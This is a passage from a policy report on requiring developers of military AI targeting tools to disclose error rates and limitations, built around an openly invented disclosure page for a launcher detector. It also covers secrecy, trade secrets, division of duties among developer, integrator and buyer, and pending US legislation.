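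| Incidents since delivery | One user reported 14 fuel tankers labelled as launchers at a depot. Correction due in version 3.3 | Whether to recheck targets already on the list |

Suppose a headquarters watches the district described in Section 2, where 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers. With the error rates in the table, the detector would label about 288 vehicles as launchers in summer and 565 in snow. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 48 hours of work in summer and 94 in snow. Six analysts working eight-hour days could finish the summer list in one day, but the snow list would take them two. By then, some of the launchers will have moved. The commander could add analysts, accept only vehicles that a radar also identifies, or stop using the detector until spring.

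A planner choosing a route for aircraft would care more about recall. In snow the detector would miss about 30 of the 100 launchers, or 43 if recall is at the low end of its range. According to the entry on excluded uses, the planner should not treat an unmarked road as safe.

The snow results are also less certain than they look, because all 60 launchers came from three satellite passes. The true range is probably wider (see Section 5). The apparent decline since version 3.1 is a difference of three launchers and could easily be due to chance. A northern army would have good reason to run its own snow test before installing the update.

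The confidence scores need the most care. In the desert test, 93% of the high-scoring labels were right, but launchers made up about 7% of the vehicles there, compared with 1% in the district. The detector gave high scores to 279 of 400 launchers and 21 of 5,000 other vehicles. At those rates, it would give high scores to about 70 launchers and 42 other vehicles in the district, so only about 63% of the high-scoring labels would be right. In snow, about 16% would be right. A buyer can calculate these percentages only if the developer discloses the counts as well as the test percentages.

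### Who needs to read it

An operator of a decision-support system who has 45 seconds per target won't read a page of statistics, so they need a short warning at the moment of use, such as "Snow: most labels are wrong" beside the label. An autonomous weapon attacks without waiting for an operator, so the commander needs the information before anyone activates the weapon.

| Reader | What they need | When |
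|---|---|---|
| Operator | Warnings for the current conditions, and known triggers | During use |
| Commander and legal adviser | The full page | Before authorising use |
| Tester | The full page, the research plan and detailed test results | Before acceptance and after each update |
| Legislature | A summary of tests, limits and serious incidents, with secret figures in an annex | Before first use, then every year |
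| Public | The system's purpose and supplier, whether it has passed adequate tests, and the findings of investigations | Every year |

The legal adviser needs the false-positive rate for a weapons review (see Section 7) and can use the list of untested conditions to recommend limits, such as keeping the detector out of cities.

Legislators have proposed several ways to divide secret from public information. Gillibrand's bill would give the armed services committees 15 days' notice before the Pentagon first used a category of high-risk AI, along with a summary of its testing and limitations. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after use began. Slotkin's bill combines unclassified notices with classified annexes, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which warns that the annexes could hide important details from the public.

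An earlier bill from Senator Peter Welch would have created a list of AI weapons and targeting tools, with yearly risk assessments. The assessments would have covered accuracy and potential harm to civilians, according to his office's *Welch Introduces New Bill to Examine Risks of AI* (2024). ExecutiveGov reports that the list would have been unclassified as far as possible, with an optional classified appendix. AGORA, a database of AI laws, records the bill as defunct in its entry *AWARE Act of 2024*, but Toh and Ayoub still recommend it as a starting point. They also want agencies to publish unclassified summaries of high-impact systems, with links to purchasing records. Those summaries would let outsiders ask why a system was in use before testing was finished, without helping anyone choose a target.

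### Secrecy and trade secrets

An enemy who obtained the invented disclosure would learn to move launchers in snow and cover them with nets. That is a good reason to keep the figures from the public, but commanders need them to assign analysts. The enemy might guess that snow causes trouble even without knowing how much. Every copy increases the risk of a leak, and a central store of weaknesses would be an obvious target for spies. Bynum's amendment addresses this with strict access controls and secure storage. A developer could also send each unit only the entries for its own region.

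Companies may object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Most of the invented page wouldn't help a competitor copy the detector, because it contains no code or model weights. The make-up of the training data is more sensitive, since it may reveal what a firm spent years collecting, but the firm could disclose the number of snow images without sharing the images. American freedom-of-information law already has broad exemptions for trade secrets. Toh and Ayoub criticise these exemptions for keeping basic facts from the public, but the exemptions also weaken a firm's case for withholding the same facts from the buyer.

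The buyer needs to settle this before signing. In Janssens and Middeldorp's invented example of a refusal (see Section 5), the army asked only after it had bought the software.

### Models with unforeseeable uses

The developer of a general-purpose model has a stronger objection, because it can't list error rates for every task its customers might think of and may not be allowed to see the secret ones. A rule that required such a list would lead developers to either guess or refuse to sell.

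Dividing the duty to disclose among the developer, the integrator and the buyer would meet most of this objection. The developer would disclose the general tendencies it has found in the model, such as guessing when a document lacks an answer. The integrator would test the finished product, with its instructions, search tool and databases, and report how often its summaries omit a protected site. The buyer would tell the other two how it plans to use the product, in as much detail as secrecy allows.

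The integrator's disclosure is essential because some faults appear only when components are combined. During a US Navy exercise off California, crews had trouble coordinating drone boats from one company that ran another's autonomy software, and the Navy paused the exercise for safety reasons. Anduril, which supplied the software, said it later fixed the problems. Accurate but separate disclosures about the boats and the software might not have revealed the problem.

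### Warnings that protect only the developer

A duty to disclose could also lead to long lists of warnings, because a developer that fears lawsuits has reason to mention every conceivable failure. Important warnings would then be hard to find, and if something went wrong, the developer could say that it had told the commander. Before the war with Iran, officers reportedly bypassed general alerts about old data, so adding more alerts of that kind is unlikely to help.

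A better rule would count a warning only if it gives the condition, the size of the effect and something the reader can do about it. For example, "In snow, the detector misses about three launchers in ten, so use a second sensor" would count, but "Performance may vary" would not. Courts could apply the same standard when deciding whether a developer had warned the government under *Boyle*. Limiting the commander's version to one page would also force the developer to put the most important weaknesses first, while testers would get the full list.

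Even a specific warning can unfairly shift blame to a reader who can't act on it. A commander who has no second sensor and is under orders to use the detector gains little from knowing its recall. The officer who gave the order should therefore receive the disclosure too.

### Whose job is it to judge fitness?

Many in industry would say that judging whether a product is fit for war is the buyer's job. The law largely supports them. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that the British state may use only systems that comply with the laws of war, while industry is not obliged to make its products comply. Only the state knows its targets, its rules of engagement and how much risk it will accept.

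But the buyer can make that judgement only with the relevant facts, and the developer has some of them. A duty to disclose leaves the decision with the buyer. In that respect it is easier to defend than a supplier's ban on certain uses, which the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic.

The buyer also has to define its requirements. Sari and Evans want the Ministry of Defence to work out what the law requires of AI systems and tell companies before they spend money on products that Britain can't lawfully use. They note that the ministry's main policy on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. In the American headset programme, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that officials hadn't defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the device, an omission that disclosure from Microsoft couldn't have fully made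 up for.

Developers can also be asked for proof too early. Janssens and Middeldorp argue that requiring a developer to prove, without any operational context, that its software can tell civilian objects from military ones may stop useful work and create a false impression that the software is lawful. A prototype's disclosure might therefore contain little more than the training data and a long list of untested conditions. The developer would add the error rates before the army used the system in combat.

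A duty to disclose would cost small firms more, relative to their size, than large ones. Critics of the 1962 pricing law complain that its paperwork deters new companies, and Bynum's list of software, data and hardware could deter them too. The invented disclosure page would cost much less because it mostly reports tests that a competent developer would run anyway. The buyer could pay for any additional tests, as the government already reimburses contractors for complying with the pricing law.

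Finally, someone in the government has to read what developers send. The Defense Innovation Unit's review found that the Pentagon depended on vendors to monitor themselves, and the Pentagon has since cut its testing office (see Section 5). It has also relied on Scale AI, which sells it language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Without independent testers, a false entry in a disclosure could go unnoticed until the software failed in use.
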